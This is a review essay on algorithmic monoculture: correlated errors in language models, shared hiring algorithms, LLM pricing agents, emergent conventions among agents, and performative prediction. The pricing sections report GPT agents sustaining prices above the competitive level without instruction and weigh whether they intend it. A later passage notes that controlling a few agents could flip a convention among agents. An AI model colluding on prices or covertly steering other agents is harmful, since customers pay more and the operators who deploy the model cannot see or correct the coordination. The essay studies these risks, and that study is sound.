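If its rival uses recruiters, a firm raises its chance of hiring Ann from 44.2 to 46.3 per cent by switching to the algorithm. If the rival has already switched, the firm still raises its chance by switching too, from 43.1 to 43.8 per cent. So both firms switch, and each ends up with a 43.8 per cent chance of hiring Ann, down from 44.2 per cent when both used recruiters.

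The algorithm improves the first firm's choice, ranking Ann first 60.2 per cent of the time, compared with 57.1 per cent for recruiters. But when the first firm hires someone else, the second firm can correct the mistake by hiring Ann. Its own recruiters would pick her 73.0 per cent of the time. If it uses the algorithm's list instead, it takes the next name, which is Ann's only 68.8 per cent of the time, because a ranking that has already put someone above Ann is more likely to have placed her far too low.

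The loss occurs only if the algorithm is good enough for both firms to adopt but not good enough to make up for the lost second opinion. If each pair of candidates in the wrong order made the algorithm's ranking 2.4 times less likely, one of the firms would hire Ann 89.1 per cent of the time, and sharing the algorithm would give better results than using recruiters. The result also depends on how mistakes arise. In another common model, Plackett–Luce, the second choice works like a fresh draw from the remaining candidates, so sharing a ranking does no harm.

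The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples are small. With three firms and four candidates, each firm gets an average quality of 0.551 with the shared algorithm and 0.552 without it. In another example, the total falls by about 4 per cent. They can also construct cases where bad hires cost more than they produce and the total turns negative. But *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), which works out the largest possible loss in a related hiring market, concludes that monoculture in that market does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) finds that results can improve drastically when firms use a shared algorithm's output strategically instead of just following its recommendations.

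### How alike language models are

The practical importance of these results depends on how often different models make the same mistakes. Outcome homogenization means that the same people get bad outcomes from many systems. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) measures it as the chance that all of k models fail the same person. If each model fails her with probability q and the failures are independent, this chance is qᵏ. For example, if five lenders' models each have an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly refusing an applicant, all five will wrongly refuse her one time in 100,000. If the lenders share one model with the same error rate, they will all wrongly refuse her one time in ten.

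Rishi Bommasani and colleagues introduced a measure of outcome homogenization in 2022. They studied whether models built from shared components, such as the same training data, tend to fail the same people. Toups and colleagues extended this work to deployed systems in 2023.

More recently, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared language models directly in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong. Across 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, whereas random guessing among the three wrong answers would have produced a match a third of the time. In a second set of 349 models, pairs agreed 42 per cent of the time, against 13 per cent by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed. A Google model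 and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions they both missed, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models.

Shared errors also weaken attempts to check one model with another. Kim and colleagues found that a language model used as a judge overrates models weaker than itself, because it accepts wrong answers it would have given too. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and another kind of AI judge, and paying for a vendor's higher-tier model did not remove the correlation.

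Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argue that such findings depend on how much agreement one should expect from independent models. Suppose two models each answer 70 per cent of questions correctly. If their errors were unrelated, they would both be right or both wrong on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58 per cent of the questions. But if half the questions are easy and half are hard, and each model gets 95 per cent of the easy ones and 45 per cent of the hard ones right, they will both be right or both wrong on 70.5 per cent of the questions, even if they have nothing in common except the test.

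When Jo and colleagues adjusted for question difficulty in the data Kim and colleagues had used, the excess agreement shrank substantially, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. But this correction can also hide real monoculture. The analysis treats a question as hard if most models get it wrong, so a blind spot that all the models share can look like a hard question. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models looked independent, although they probably share much of their design and training. The correlation appeared only when the researchers added other companies' models.

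An applicant whom every model rejects is harmed just as much if her case is hard as if the models are flawed, but switching to another company's model is more likely to help her if the models are the source of the errors. Cohen and colleagues give an example in which the cause is missing data. If a group of qualified people makes up one in 1,000 of the population, a random sample of 1,000 has a 37 per cent chance of including none of them. Every model trained on that sample may then reject the whole group, even if it is accurate overall. Retraining on the same sample cannot add the missing people, but a sample of 5,000 would reduce the chance of missing the group to under 1 per cent.

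Models might also behave alike by default but differ when they have a reason to. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tested this by asking 16 language models and 301 people to name things such as a city, a colour or a flower. Some received no instruction about matching, while others were told they would be rewarded only if their answer differed from a partner's.

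| Pair | Agreement with no reason to match or differ | Agreement when only different answers earn a reward |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 27% |
| Two different models | 36% | 8% |

The models responded to the incentive to give different answers, but copies of one model still gave the same answer far more often than people did. They were capable of more variety, since copies agreed only 12 per cent of the time when the researchers told them to list up to 100 answers and pick one at random. When matching answers earned the reward, copies agreed 72 per cent of the time and people 31 per cent. This ability to match answers may help sellers who share one pricing model keep prices high. The comparison with people is not exact, since the people could win a real dollar while the models, tested in November 2025, only read about a reward.

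### Applicants whom every firm rejects

The most common objection to monoculture concerns people whom every firm turns away. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) recounts the writer Cathy O'Neil's story of Kyle Behm, who was rejected repeatedly before he learned that all the firms were using the same algorithm. It had apparently marked him down because of his mental health condition. The philosopher Kathleen Creel argues that such people could reasonably reject the whole system if an alternative would shut out fewer people without imposing much burden. Her preferred alternative is for each firm to add some randomness to its screening.

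Kim and colleagues simulated hiring using real résumés and job descriptions. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants, as ranked by its language model. If 20 firms chose at random, only 0.75²⁰, or 0.3 per cent, of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly selected language model, about 20 per cent got none. If every firm used the same model for the same job description, 75 per cent would get none, however many firms there were. Some of the applicants without interviews may have been unsuitable for the job.

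Hedden and Raghavan reply that an interview is of little use to someone who doesn't get the job, and that sharing an algorithm does not change the number of jobs. They consider three candidates, A, B and C, and two firms that hire one person each. If the firms share an algorithm, it can rank the candidates in six ways, and C gets no job in the two rankings that put C last. If each firm has its own algorithm, there are 6 × 6 = 36 possible pairs of rankings. C gets no job in the six pairs where the first firm ranks A top (two of its six rankings) and the second ranks B above C (three of its six). C also gets no job in the six pairs where the first firm ranks B top and the second ranks A above C. The total is 12 of 36, so C's risk is one third in both cases.

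This refutes the claim that monoculture must leave more people without work, since one person always loses when three compete for two jobs. But the calculation treats every ranking as equally likely, so it can't show who will lose when algorithms are biased. Hedden and Raghavan accept that if every available algorithm ranked one group or another at the bottom, a shared algorithm would be certain to exclude a whole group, while separate algorithms might not. If no algorithm had such an extreme bias, only separate algorithms could exclude a whole group, because a candidate who comes second on every list can still lose each job to a different person.

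A shared algorithm also need not leave the same people out every year, because the people left jobless change when the bottom of its ranking changes. With separate algorithms, even reversing every ranking may not change who is left out. Suppose two firms each hire one of three candidates, and one firm ranks them A, B, C while the other ranks them C, B, A. B is left without a job, and would be even if both firms reversed their rankings.

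The reply works best where the number of places is fixed. Hedden and Raghavan think it also applies roughly to loans and university places, but not to film awards, because the same actor can win them all. It also would not apply to a fraud check that many banks share, because any number of customers can pass.

When Kim and colleagues simulated a market in which each firm filled one job, applicants who found work got jobs they liked better if the firms shared a model. The firms wanted the same people, who could then choose among firms. A shared model also reduced the advantage of applying widely. Applicants who sent 30 applications were about twice as likely to find work as those who sent one, compared with about seven times as likely when firms ranked people at random. Among the markets that used language models, firms made the worst hires when they all used the same randomly chosen model.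 They made the best hires when they used the latest models from several companies, even though those models' errors were more alike than those of models chosen at random.

### Lost information and less exploration

Hedden and Raghavan find the objections about information more persuasive. Several separate assessments contain more information than any one of them, which is why a second opinion helped the firms find Ann. Ballestero and colleagues give a similar example, in which half of all applicants are highly productive and two firms' AI agents can read either CVs or letters, which are equally informative. The share of people hired who are highly productive is 69 per cent if both agents read the same source and 73 per cent if they read different ones.

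Monoculture can also reduce exploration, which means trying options whose value is uncertain. Suppose a good restaurant happens to serve its first few reviewers a bad meal. If everyone follows one guide that recommends only the places with the best average score, nobody returns, so no new reviews correct the restaurant's score. If there were several guides that did not share reviews, another guide might still recommend it. If three independent guides each had a one-in-five chance of wrongly dropping the restaurant, the chance that all three would do so would be less than one in a hundred.

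Hedden and Raghavan prove that, over a long enough period, a society with several separate pools of information is more likely to identify the better of two options than one with a single pool. In a hiring market, firms cannot all hire the same person, so they have to try candidates further down the list. Even so, separate assessments performed better than a shared one in a simulation of 200 rounds of hiring from 100 candidates.

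As a remedy, Hedden and Raghavan propose an ensemble, a single algorithm that combines the scores of many, for example by averaging them. They simulated 1,000 candidates whose abilities had a standard deviation of 1, and gave each firm's estimates independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. Averaging the estimates of n firms reduces the standard deviation of the error to 0.5/√n, or 0.1 with 25 firms. The ensemble chose slightly better people than separate algorithms did, and both chose better people than an ordinary shared algorithm. In the simulation of repeated hiring, the total performance of the people hired was also much better with the ensemble than with separate assessments.

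Averaging removes only errors that differ between firms. If all the models undervalue the same group, their average will too. Averaging may also be too expensive, because someone has to collect all the data the separate firms would have collected, such as one firm's personality test and another's search of social media. Hedden and Raghavan expect competition to help, since a firm can profit by finding good candidates whom a shared algorithm has overlooked. But firms seldom learn how well the people they rejected would have done, so they may not notice the opportunity.

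### When people follow the same recommendation

Human reviewers could reduce these problems by using their own judgement, but only if they are willing to disagree with the AI. *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2025) describes an experiment in which more than 500 people selected candidates for 16 occupations. Some had no AI assistance, while others saw recommendations from a simulated AI. In some versions, the simulated AI favoured candidates because of their race rather than their qualifications.

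Without AI, participants chose mostly white candidates 49.3 per cent of the time and mostly non-white candidates 50.7 per cent. When the AI favoured white candidates for high-status jobs, participants chose mostly white candidates 90.4 per cent of the time. When it favoured non-white candidates, they chose mostly non-white candidates 90.7 per cent of the time. The AI influenced participants about equally in both directions, so they were not just using it to justify a preference they already had.

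The experiment tested a single simulated AI, not many systems across an economy, but a simple calculation shows what could happen if many employers used the same one. Suppose reviewers at five employers each independently follow its recommendation 90 per cent of the time. All five will follow it in 59 per cent of cases. If they ignored it and each had an even chance of making the choice it recommended, all five would match it in only 3 per cent of cases. Recruiters who have to work with the people they hire might defer less often. But having a human make the final decision at each firm does not ensure that the firms' decisions are independent.

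### A freight market that pushed back

Most models of monoculture hold the surroundings fixed, but in a real market, prices and capacity respond to what everyone chooses. In *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) simulated a freight market to see whether these responses would break up a consensus among AI agents. Each day for 30 days, 50 language-model agents chose among 20 freight carriers. Each carrier had limited daily capacity and raised its price when it had to turn customers away. When an agent's first choice was full, its load went to its second or third choice.

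In the main version, which used GPT agents and displayed all 20 carriers, the favourite carrier received between 14 and 37 of the 50 first choices on the first day, depending on the run. Claude and Gemini agents had the same favourite when Ezaki and colleagues gave them the same carriers. The three most popular carriers together received an average of 79 per cent of first choices on the first day. By the end of the month, the top three's share of recent choices had fallen to 42 per cent, compared with 18 per cent if agents had chosen at random.

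Capacity limits caused most of the shift away from the original favourite, by forcing agents to use other carriers. When Ezaki and colleagues made prices change more slowly, the favourite lost customers more slowly but ended with about the same share. The overflow also gave poorly rated carriers a chance to show their reliability, the kind of forced exploration that Hedden and Raghavan expect in hiring. One carrier had a true reliability of 0.90 but started with a rating of 0.25 from only four reviews. It then carried 81 loads and finished with a rating of 0.84.

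This correction raised the average price from 0.53 to 0.96 and halved the shippers' surplus, the value they got from shipping minus what they paid. Outcomes varied widely across the simulated markets, and in some of them a few carriers remained dominant throughout the month.

Displaying each carrier's remaining capacity worked much better than waiting for the market to adjust. It reduced the top three carriers' final share to 29 per cent, compared with 46 per cent across ten runs without it, and doubled the shippers' surplus. Dividing the agents among GPT, Claude and Gemini had no clear effect, although five runs may have been too few to detect a modest one. The choice of model still mattered when every agent used the same one. With all 20 carriers on display, the top three's final share averaged 43 per cent with GPT agents and 51 per cent with Gemini agents, but never rose above 31 per cent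 with Claude agents.

Ezaki and colleagues regard the crowding on the first day as an upper bound because every agent worked from the same prompt template. Real companies would write their own instructions and have different contracts and needs. Nobody yet knows how much of this variety would be needed to break up the crowding before market forces do.

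## How AI agents coordinate without an agreement

The agents in the simulated freight market crowded onto the same carriers because they judged the carriers in the same way. Agents can also come to behave alike by repeatedly adjusting to one another without an agreement, which is called tacit coordination. For instance, two shops may both keep their prices high because each has learned that if it cuts them, the other will too. A convention is a pattern that a group shares even though another would have worked just as well, such as shaking hands rather than bowing.

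Software can also carry out an ordinary conspiracy. *AI and collusion* (2026), a post by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), describes two poster sellers who agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon Marketplace and then used pricing software to implement the agreement. Those sellers directly intended the result. It is less clear what happens when sellers never communicate and each tells a program only to earn as much as possible.

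### A pricing game with two sellers

Much of the research uses one simulated market. Two sellers offer similar products, which cost 1 each to make, to 100 possible customers. If the sellers charge p₁ and p₂, the first one sells

100 × e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1]

units, where the final 1 represents the option of buying nothing. A seller that raises its price therefore loses some customers to its rival and some altogether. When both charge 1.47, neither can earn more by changing only its own price, so 1.47 is the competitive price. A single owner of both businesses would charge 1.93. If these were the only two prices available, a seller's profit in each round would be as follows.

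| | Rival charges 1.93 | Rival charges 1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| Seller charges 1.93 | 33.8 | 11.8 |
| Seller charges 1.47 | 36.8 | 22.3 |

In a single round, the low price is better whatever the rival does, so both sellers choose it and earn 22.3 each. When the rounds repeat, a seller that abandons the high price gains 3.0 in the first round. But if its rival then cuts its price too and keeps it low, the seller earns 11.5 less in every later round than if both had kept the high price. Against such a rival, cutting the price is a mistake for any seller that values the next round's profit at more than about a fifth of this round's. Each seller can learn this from the prices alone. But low prices are also self-sustaining, because a seller that raises its price alone earns only 11.8.

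### Programs that learn prices by trial and error

In 2020, the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues put Q-learning programs into this market. Q-learning is a form of reinforcement learning in which a program keeps a table of estimates. The entry Q(s, p) estimates the profit, now and later, from charging price p in situation s, which here means the prices both sellers charged in the previous round. After the program earns a profit π and arrives in a new situation s′, it adjusts the entry:

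Q(s, p) ← (1 − α) Q(s, p) + α [π + δ × (the highest entry for s′)].

Here α sets how fast the program learns, and δ sets the weight given to future profit. The program usually charges the price with the highest entry but sometimes tries another at random.

This rule doesn't include retaliation, but if the rival responds to a price cut with one of its own, the program's profits fall, which gradually lowers its estimate of the value of undercutting. The programs settled on prices above the competitive level. When one lowered its price, the other followed, and prices then climbed slowly back, as *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) recounts. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023) describes a similar result with neural networks in the same market, where prices averaged 1.65 over 100 runs, about 12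 per cent above the competitive level.

Such programs learn slowly. Q-learning needs hundreds of thousands to millions of rounds to reach high prices, according to *LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026). A shop that changed its price every hour would need 114 years to complete a million rounds. Arnoud den Boer and colleagues object that no firm plans over such periods, and that the sellers would first have to coordinate, at least implicitly, on which algorithm to use. A firm could train its program in a simulation beforehand, but what the program learned would depend on how closely the simulated rival resembled the real one.

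The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol stations. Stephanie Assad and colleagues reported in 2024 that in local markets with two stations, margins rose by 28 per cent when both adopted algorithmic pricing. A margin is the part of the price above cost, so a station with a margin of 10 cents a litre would charge 2.8 cents more. The researchers had no list of stations using such software, so they inferred adoption from abrupt changes in how stations set prices. It is also unclear from the higher margins whether the software had learned to avoid price wars or was following rules its owners had chosen.

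### Language models as sellers

Large language models need no long training period in the market, because they have already been trained on a great deal of text about business. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, used a separate GPT-4 agent to set each seller's prices in Calvano's two-seller market. Before each round, an agent received the product's cost, up to 100 rounds of past prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written for itself. Its instructions made long-run profit the top priority and did not mention collusion, price wars, or the fact that the rival was a program. The agents could affect each other only through their prices.

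Fish and colleagues tested two versions of the instructions that differed by a few lines, running each version 21 times for 300 rounds. One told the agent to avoid actions that "undermine profitability". The other encouraged risky experiments and added that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". With the wording about selling more, prices averaged 1.69 over the last 50 rounds, about 15 per cent above the competitive level, and each seller earned 28.6 a round, compared with 22.3 at the competitive level. With the wording about profitability, prices were substantially higher, sometimes higher than a monopolist would charge, and profits came close to the monopoly level. Agents without the reminder about sales also said, when asked, that lower prices usually sell more, so the reminder did not supply missing knowledge.

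When Fish and colleagues told agents to prefer earlier profits to later ones, prices hardly moved, even though in theory sellers who care less about the future should find undercutting more attractive. The agents also expressed concern about price wars more often in their notes. In February 2026, the researchers repeated the experiment with a newer model, GPT-5.2, using the wording about profitability. Prices averaged 1.79, still about 22 per cent above the competitive level.

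Of the 239 sentences in the agents' notes that mentioned price wars, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such notes influenced prices, Fish and colleagues returned to earlier points in the runs, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it choose again. This raised prices substantially, while sentences about undercutting lowered them by 0.04 on average. The notes therefore affected behaviour, but concern about price wars can only partly explain the agents' pricing, since the original agents mentioned them in fewer than three of every thousand sentences.

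The agents also responded mildly to each other's prices. Under the wording about profitability, when a seller cut its price by 0.10, its rival's price in the next round was about 0.01 lower. If this average response held for larger changes, a seller that permanently cut its price from 1.93 to 1.70 would bring its rival's price down only to about 1.88, and its own profit would rise from 33.8 to about 39. Rare reactions could be much more severe than this average, but when Fish and colleagues gave the two sellers different wordings, the one with the wording about selling more charged less than its rival and earned more. The high prices probably resulted partly from sellers missing profitable price cuts, as well as from retaliation.

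Many economists reserve "collusion" for high prices that sellers sustain by rewarding and punishing one another, and attribute other cases to sellers' failure to find their best strategy. Fish and colleagues use a broader definition, which covers any prices above the competitive level that learning algorithms produce without human design. Customers pay the same either way, but the cause affects how long high prices are likely to last. If sellers have missed a better strategy, prices are likely to fall once one of them finds it, whereas effective retaliation gives sellers a reason not to cut prices.

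### High prices without threats

Sellers can also keep prices high without threats, even if both successfully pursue their own revenue. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove this for a market in which one seller commits to a learning algorithm and a second seller then chooses its prices. The first seller can use any algorithm that does about as well over time as the best single price would have done in hindsight.

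In a simple example, two sellers offer a product that costs nothing to make, and each day one customer buys it from the cheaper seller, paying at most 1.00. The second seller charges 1.00 on a random half of the days and 0.50 on the others, whatever the first seller does. The first seller's algorithm would sell every day at 0.49 and earn 0.49 a day. At 0.99 it sells on only half the days but earns 0.495 a day, so it settles on 0.99. The second seller makes the sale on its cheap days and earns 0.25 a day. Customers pay about 0.75 on average, although ordinary competition would have pushed the price almost to zero.

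The second seller never reacts to its rival, so it cannot be punishing anyone. It could earn more for a while by charging 0.98 every day, but the first seller's algorithm would then learn to charge less. Ordinary learning discourages undercutting here much as a threat would. But the result depends on how the sellers choose their methods. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues also prove that when both sellers in this kind of market use certain common learning algorithms, prices fall to the competitive level.

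Cao and Hu describe another route to high prices, in which both sellers follow recommendations from the same AI model. In one version of their game, each seller earns 3 if both charge a high price and 2 if both charge a low one. If their prices differ, the cheaper seller earns 3.5 and the other 1.5. In each round, the model favours high prices with probability θ and low prices otherwise. Each seller then has an independent probability ρ of being recommended the favoured price. The provider later retrains the model on both sellers' results, which raises θ if high prices earned more on average than low ones.

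Suppose θ starts at ½. If ρ is 0.9, a seller told to charge the high price usually has a rival with the same advice. Sellers with high prices earn 2.73 on average and sellers with low prices 2.27, so retraining raises θ. If ρ is 0.7, the recommendations differ more often, the averages become 2.37 and 2.63, and retraining lowers θ. High prices can last only if ρ exceeds

ρ_c = ½ [1 + √((2 − r)/r)],

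where r is half of what each seller earns when both prices are high. Here r is 1.5 and the threshold is about 0.79.

Above the threshold, the market has two stable states. When ρ is 0.9, a model that starts with θ below about 0.08 drifts towards recommending low prices. One that starts above that point ends with θ at about 0.92, and each seller then charges the high price 84 per cent of the time. At every stage, a seller would earn more by ignoring the advice and always charging the low price. But high prices look profitable in the data because the two sellers tend to charge them together, and retraining on this correlation leads the model to recommend them.

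Companies often set language models to give consistent answers, which raises ρ. In their June 2026 revision, *Supracompetitive Pricing Under AI Monoculture*, Cao and Hu stress that the market moves towards competition if sellers use different providers, add random variation or override the advice. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing*, by Jo, Wilson and colleagues (2025), presents a formal model which also implies that customers lose as sellers' algorithms become more correlated. Both results are theoretical, and Cao and Hu's feedback loop works only if the provider learns which recommendations were profitable. The high prices in the experiments by Fish and colleagues arose without such a loop, since the models' developers did not train on the agents' queries.

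Something similar happened in simulations of trading bots by the finance professor Itay Goldstein and colleagues, Fortune reported. In one version, the bots learned that widespread aggressive trading could make the market more volatile, so they held back. In another, bots that lost money on a risky trade avoided that strategy from then on, even when it would have been more profitable, so they never collected the evidence that would have corrected their mistake. The researchers called this "artificial stupidity". Because all the bots made the same mistake, they all traded cautiously, and Goldstein said that "in the long run, it's good for them".

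### How well the simulations might carry over

Research summarised in *Institutional AI* (2026) found that automatic repricing is already common on Amazon Marketplace, so programs there often compete with other programs. But real markets have more sellers than simulated ones, as well as changing costs and a mixture of software. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that differences between agents lowered high prices, although differences in model size alone did not. *Smart Agent-Based Modelling with LLMs* (Neves and Bussmann, 2026) also found prices above the competitive level, but results varied between English and Portuguese instructions.

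Longer runs may also give different results. The economics consultancy Keystone found that o3-mini, a reasoning model, reached the competitive price within 500 to 700 rounds. GPT-4o took longer and sometimes had not reached it after 3,000. Keystone concluded that better reasoning makes high prices less likely. GPT-5.2, also a reasoning model, still charged high prices in the experiment by Fish and colleagues, but that experiment ended after 300 rounds. Both findings could be correct if high prices last for hundreds of rounds and then fade. At one price change a day, 300 rounds is most of a year, which is long enough to matter to customers. The CMA describes the evidence as early, with no overall consensus.

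### What the sellers and their agents intended

A merchant could in good faith give a pricing agent the instructions that Fish and colleagues used. When the researchers asked ChatGPT in October 2024 whether its help with prices would lead to collusion, the answer was no. A merchant who believed this would neither want high prices across the market nor know that they were likely.

It is harder to rule out intent in the agents themselves. Suppose an agent keeps its price high to prevent a price war, but would undercut its rival if the rival's price were certain to stay high. By the test of Ward and colleagues, the agent then intends the rival's price to stay high, as a means to its own profit. The planted notes about price wars fit this interpretation, though nobody has tested whether the agent would cut its price if the rival's were guaranteed to stay high.

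Other mechanisms give less reason to suspect intent. A bot that avoids aggressive trades because one lost money is not trying to influence other bots. In Cao and Hu's model, the sellers follow advice and retraining favours whatever earned more, so high prices can emerge even if no part of the system represents them as a goal. Similar prices can therefore come from agents that deliberately avoid competing or from agents that have merely learned from misleading data.

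### The naming game

Unlike a seller who may be tempted to undercut a high price, someone who follows a convention has no reason to break it, so conventions can last without any threat of punishment. For example, a person who drives on the left where everyone else drives on the right only causes trouble for themselves. A group must still somehow settle on a convention.

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) used a naming game to test whether language models can coordinate without an agreement. In the standard version, 24 agents running on the same model played in randomly chosen pairs. Each agent picked one of ten letters without seeing its partner's choice. Both agents gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent's instructions listed its last five encounters, with both players'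 letters and the points it had received. The instructions described a game with one partner and did not mention a wider group.

If every agent chose at random, a pair would match one time in ten, and each player would lose 35 points per encounter on average. Few pairs matched at first, but chance matches made some letters more common, and agents that encountered those letters tended to adopt them. In most runs the whole population shared a letter by about the fifteenth round, although Llama 2, the oldest of the four models tested, took longer. Populations of 200 agents also reached agreement. No agent had a goal for the group, because points depended only on matching one partner at a time.

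When agents running on Llama 3.1 could choose only the letters Q or M, they chose M 50.8 per cent of the time in their first encounter, which over 10,000 trials is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. By their third encounter they chose M 56.3 per cent of the time, and populations came to favour it. Flint Ashery and colleagues call this a collective bias because it appeared in groups of agents that had shown no preference when tested alone.

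The same experiment shows where the bias came from. Agents that had played M against a partner's Q, and then Q against a partner's M, chose M next 84.8 per cent of the time. When the letters were swapped throughout that history, they chose Q only 45.1 per cent of the time. The agents had no preference before they began to play, but they treated the letters differently once they had a mixed record. Interaction turned this asymmetry into a bias of the whole group. Testing agents individually would reveal the asymmetry only if they were given such histories, so safety tests that examine only a model's first answer would miss it.

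### How a minority can overturn a convention

Once a population had settled on a letter, it normally kept using that letter. Flint Ashery and colleagues then added committed agents that always played the other letter, to find how many were needed to convert the rest. An agent that knew everyone's current letter would earn the most by keeping the old letter until half of its possible partners used the new one, but agents with short memories can switch much sooner.

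Suppose each ordinary agent in a large population plays whichever letter most of its last five partners used. If 25 per cent of the population are committed to using a new letter, about a tenth of the ordinary agents will have met it in at least three of their last five encounters and will switch. This raises the new letter's share to 33 per cent, so more agents meet it, and the share grows to 40, 49 and then 61 per cent, and soon everyone uses it. If only 10 per cent are committed, the share stops at about 11 per cent. The tipping point for this rule is about 17 per cent committed.

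The language models had very different tipping points. In a population of 48 agents running on Llama 3, a single committed agent, or 2 per cent, was enough to make the population abandon the letter that the model favoured less. A Llama 2 population required a majority of 67 per cent. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned the less favoured letter without any committed agents. Experiments with people in similar games support a threshold of about 25 per cent, according to Flint Ashery and colleagues, but the spread among models suggests that a figure for people is a poor guide to AI agents. Someone who wanted to change a convention among agents might need to control very few of them, and the change would then have a deliberate cause even if the other agents had no such aim.

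### Whether the models already knew the game

Language models were probably trained on much of the decades of research on coordination games. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that agents might reproduce what is in this research, and that the results would look the same as if the agents had developed a convention themselves. They showed the rules to 14 models and asked what the game resembled. Most models identified a coordination game and answered that a player should repeat a letter after a success. Many also predicted that the players would converge. Barrie and Törnberg add that part of the convergence is trivial, because the simulation's code narrows an agent's options to the letter that last produced a match.

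In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) answer that agreement within a pair does not explain agreement across a population. Different pairs first succeed with different letters, so the population would stay divided if every agent kept using the letter that first worked for it. When the researchers asked models whether the game involved one opponent or many, every response assumed one, so the models were not reciting a known result about populations. Remembered advice to repeat a successful letter also would not explain why a few committed agents could replace an established letter, or why Llama 3.1 populations switched from one letter to another unprompted.

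The reply is persuasive about these group results, but it does not rule out that each agent's habit of repeating a success comes from its training data. Flint Ashery and colleagues accept that repeating a success would be a natural inference from the rules. The experiment would then be weak evidence about how human societies form conventions, because the agents may be imitating published accounts of human behaviour. It would still be useful evidence about what AI agents will do, since the agents that companies deploy have similar training. Fish and colleagues raise a related possibility, that models trained on research papers and court cases about collusion might become more likely to set collusive prices.

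### How such patterns could reach people

Among the studies described here, only the one on German petrol stations measured prices that the public paid. The rest show what programs do in simulated markets and games. In *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) consider the naming game too small and its agents too alike to count as a society. People rarely see agents coordinate, but they could encounter the results as prices, default settings or standard wording.

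Drivers can see a high petrol price, though comparing two stations does not help them if both have raised their margins. A convention can be harder to notice. If agents that draft contracts all settled on one version of a clause, their clients might assume it was the normal wording, with no sign that another version would have worked as well. Nobody has yet shown that conventions formed among agents spread to people this way. People might also resist such conventions, as the players in the traffic experiment did, but only if they had an alternative and could tell it was better.

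*Institutional AI* cites a 2026 study by Affonso in which online platforms and sellers, without any agreement, separately learned strategies that exploited the biases of AI shopping agents, and consumers lost out. A customer whose agent was exploited this way might see only the product it bought, not the cheaper ones it passed over.

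## Recommendation systems that learn from the choices they shape

Pricing agents and agents playing a naming game adjust to one another, and so do a recommender and its users. If the recommender predicts that someone will enjoy cookery videos, it shows them more, and their viewing history fills with them. When the company retrains the recommender on that history, the prediction looks correct, partly because it helped produce the viewing.

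### Predictions that change what they predict

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) defines a prediction as performative if it influences the outcome it is supposed to predict. In the paper's example, a bank's model rates a loan applicant as likely to default, so the bank charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. A prediction can also make its outcome less likely, as when drivers avoid a road because an app predicts a jam there.

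Companies usually respond to changing data by retraining their models. Let D(θ) stand for the data people generate once a company has deployed a model with settings θ, and let ℓ(z; θ) be that model's error on a data point z. Retraining chooses

next θ = the θ′ with the lowest average ℓ(z; θ′) over data z from D(θ).

A model is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data it causes, so that retraining returns the same model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges on a single stable model if ε < γ/β. Here ε limits how far the data can shift when the model changes by one unit, while β and γ describe the shape of the error measure. For a model that predicts a single number and uses squared error, β equals γ, so the condition is that people's behaviour moves by less than the prediction does. If the response is stronger, retraining may never converge.

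A stable model can be less accurate than another available model. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. Suppose the coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time when the forecast is 50 per cent, and each ten-point increase in the forecast raises the true chance by two points. Retraining settles on a forecast of 75 per cent, which matches the true chance exactly. But a forecast of 83 per cent has a slightly lower average squared error, 0.183 instead of 0.188, even though the true chance is then only 77 per cent. The error is lower because the higher forecast makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict.

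The same difference matters for intent. A recommender optimised for long-run accuracy can become more accurate by making people more predictable, so it could intend that change under Ward and colleagues' test. A recommender that is only retrained could not, because retraining treats people's behaviour as given.

### A constructed example with one system and two

The numbers in this example are invented. Each of several video apps predicts how many minutes a person will spend watching videos in a day, and lines up that many minutes of clips. Longer queues lead to more watching, so that

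minutes watched = 10 + e × (the sum of the apps' predictions).

After each round, every app retrains and predicts the figure it has just observed. All the apps start by predicting 10 minutes.

| Minutes watched | One app, e = 0.3 | Two apps, e = 0.3 | One app, e = 0.6 | Two apps, e = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 13.0 | 16.0 | 16.0 | 22.0 |
| Round 2 | 13.9 | 19.6 | 19.6 | 36.4 |
| Round 5 | 14.3 | 23.8 | 23.8 | 99.3 |
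| Round 10 | 14.3 | 24.9 | 24.9 | 321.5 |
| Where it settles | 14.3 | 25 | 25 | Nowhere |

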